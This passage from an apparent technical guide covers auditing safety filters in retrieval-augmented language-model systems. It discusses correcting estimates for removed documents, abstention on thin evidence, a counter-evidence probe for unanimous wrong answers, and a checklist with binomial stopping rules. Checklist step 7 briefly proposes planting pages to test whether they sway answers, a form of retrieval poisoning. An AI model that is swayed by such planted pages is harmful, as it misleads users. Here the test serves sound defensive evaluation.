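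The method fails when a document can never be selected, because its probability is zero and no weighting of the other documents can represent it. Xiao and colleagues then use an interval instead, based on the same reasoning as the limits for a pool whose removed documents nobody has read. In a simulation where only 3.6% of documents could be selected, the interval always contained the true value, but with that many documents missing, an interval covers about 96% of the possible range.

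A filter with a fixed threshold creates this situation because documents above the threshold have no chance of reaching the model. CESS can correct for an agent's choices among the surviving documents, but not for the filter. The operator can correct for the filter by scoring a random sample of the removed documents offline, so no user has to see a harmful page. If each removed document has a 5% chance of selection, each sampled one represents 20 removed documents.

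Even then, the correction only produces a number. It doesn't change the one-sided answer, so its main use is to trigger a new search or a human review. It also can't measure the filter's effect. If the operator corrects a filtered search and an unfiltered one towards the same pool average, the two estimates should agree however much the filter changed the evidence. Xiao and colleagues confirmed this in 4,800 searches, where differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly (0.24 to 0.27) with the effects they measured directly. To measure a filter's effect, the operator has to run the system with and without it.

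### Abstaining when the evidence is too thin

Abstention prevents the worst outcome, a confident wrong answer, but it also turns away people whose questions the system could have answered. It works best when the leftover documents are plainly irrelevant. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the evidence for 300 claims and supplied only material written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a verdict on 43 of them, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. Abstaining correctly is much harder when the leftover documents are close to relevant, as the *CLADE* experiment showed.

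A system can also abstain partially. When Rayeed and colleagues let models answer freely from pages that named only a category of disease, 17.5% to 45.0% of the answers gave that category. Such an answer is incomplete but true, and better than a refusal for many users.

Agreement among repeated answers is a poor guide to when a model should abstain. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a medical system that samples eight answers to each question. On the MedQA set of exam questions, the first eight answers all agreed on 746 questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them. The researchers then challenged each unanimous answer by having the model write search queries for evidence against it, retrieving the results, and sampling eight more answers with the new documents included. Across three question sets, this challenge overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong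 answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

The controls on MedQA indicate that the documents caused the changes. An instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of the 746 answers when given without documents. Irrelevant documents overturned 1.0% of the wrong answers, while counter-evidence with a neutral instruction overturned 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones.

But right answers were far more common than wrong ones, so those last percentages amount to about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones, which means most of the overturned answers had been correct. An overturned answer is therefore a reason to send the question to an expert rather than adopt the new answer. The probe also fails to overturn most of the wrong answers. It took a median of 114 seconds per question, and the tests used multiple-choice questions and models with about 8 billion parameters.

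A safety filter can make the probe useless. If the search for counter-evidence passes through the same filter that removed it the first time, the search finds none and the answer passes without being tested. The operator should run the probe on the unfiltered pool, in a separate process that sends its output to a reviewer and not to the user.

### An audit checklist

The same audit should test both the current filter and any proposed remedy, since a remedy can do harm of its own.

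1. **Write the rules first.** Record the cost ratio $r$, the definition of a legitimate document, the expected stance for each question and what will count as a failure.
2. **Choose the questions.** Take some at random from the log and some from those with many removals. Add questions with known answers. For health, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) uses public test collections in which people have identified 422 helpful and 296 harmful documents.
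3. **Run each question in pairs.** Use the same saved documents, model and prompt with the filter on and off, then with the remedy. Include a run with random removals as a control.
4. **Repeat the runs.** One provider's filter in the encyclopedia test blocked a prompt ten times in a row after passing it twice. The testers accepted a pass only after three in succession. In the paired searches by Xiao and colleagues, the effect of document selection was fairly repeatable over three runs, but the effect of when the agent stopped was not.
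5. **Count documents by topic and side.** Report false positives and misses for each, and list every question on which the filter emptied one side.
6. **Score the answers.** Record accuracy and stance. For missing evidence, *EJAI* (2026) offers a simple scheme: the answer acknowledges the gap, makes an unsupported claim, or doesn't mention the topic. The third is easy to overlook because nothing in the answer is false.
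7. **Test the remedy's costs.** Add planted pages to see whether a higher threshold or a label lets them influence answers. Include questions that the surviving documents can answer, to see whether a notice causes needless abstention.
8. **Keep a record.** Log each removal with its reason and stage, as in a PRISMA flow diagram, and date every change to the filter.

The operator also needs a stopping rule, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get good results by luck. Count a failure when the answer is usually sound with the filter off and usually wrong or one-sided with it on. Suppose the operator will accept the filter only if it fails on fewer than 5% of questions:

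| Questions tested | Accept the filter | Stop and change it | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 failures or fewer | 12 or more | Test 200 more |
| 400 in total | 11 or fewer | 12 or more | |

If the true failure rate were 5%, the filter would pass at one stage or the other less than 3% of the time. These limits come from the binomial distribution, which Wang and colleagues also use to decide which questions their system may answer. The limits are valid only if the questions are independent, so five wordings of the same question count as one. After changing the filter, the operator needs new questions to test it.

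A system that passes overall may still fail too often on a high-stakes topic. Eleven failures in 400 questions is 2.75%, but if all eleven were among 40 questions about drug injuries, the failure rate on that topic would be 27.5%. Similarly, Wang and colleagues could not meet their error target with a single threshold for all questions, so they set separate thresholds for questions with immediate agreement and questions without it. On a single topic, 59 independent questions without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.
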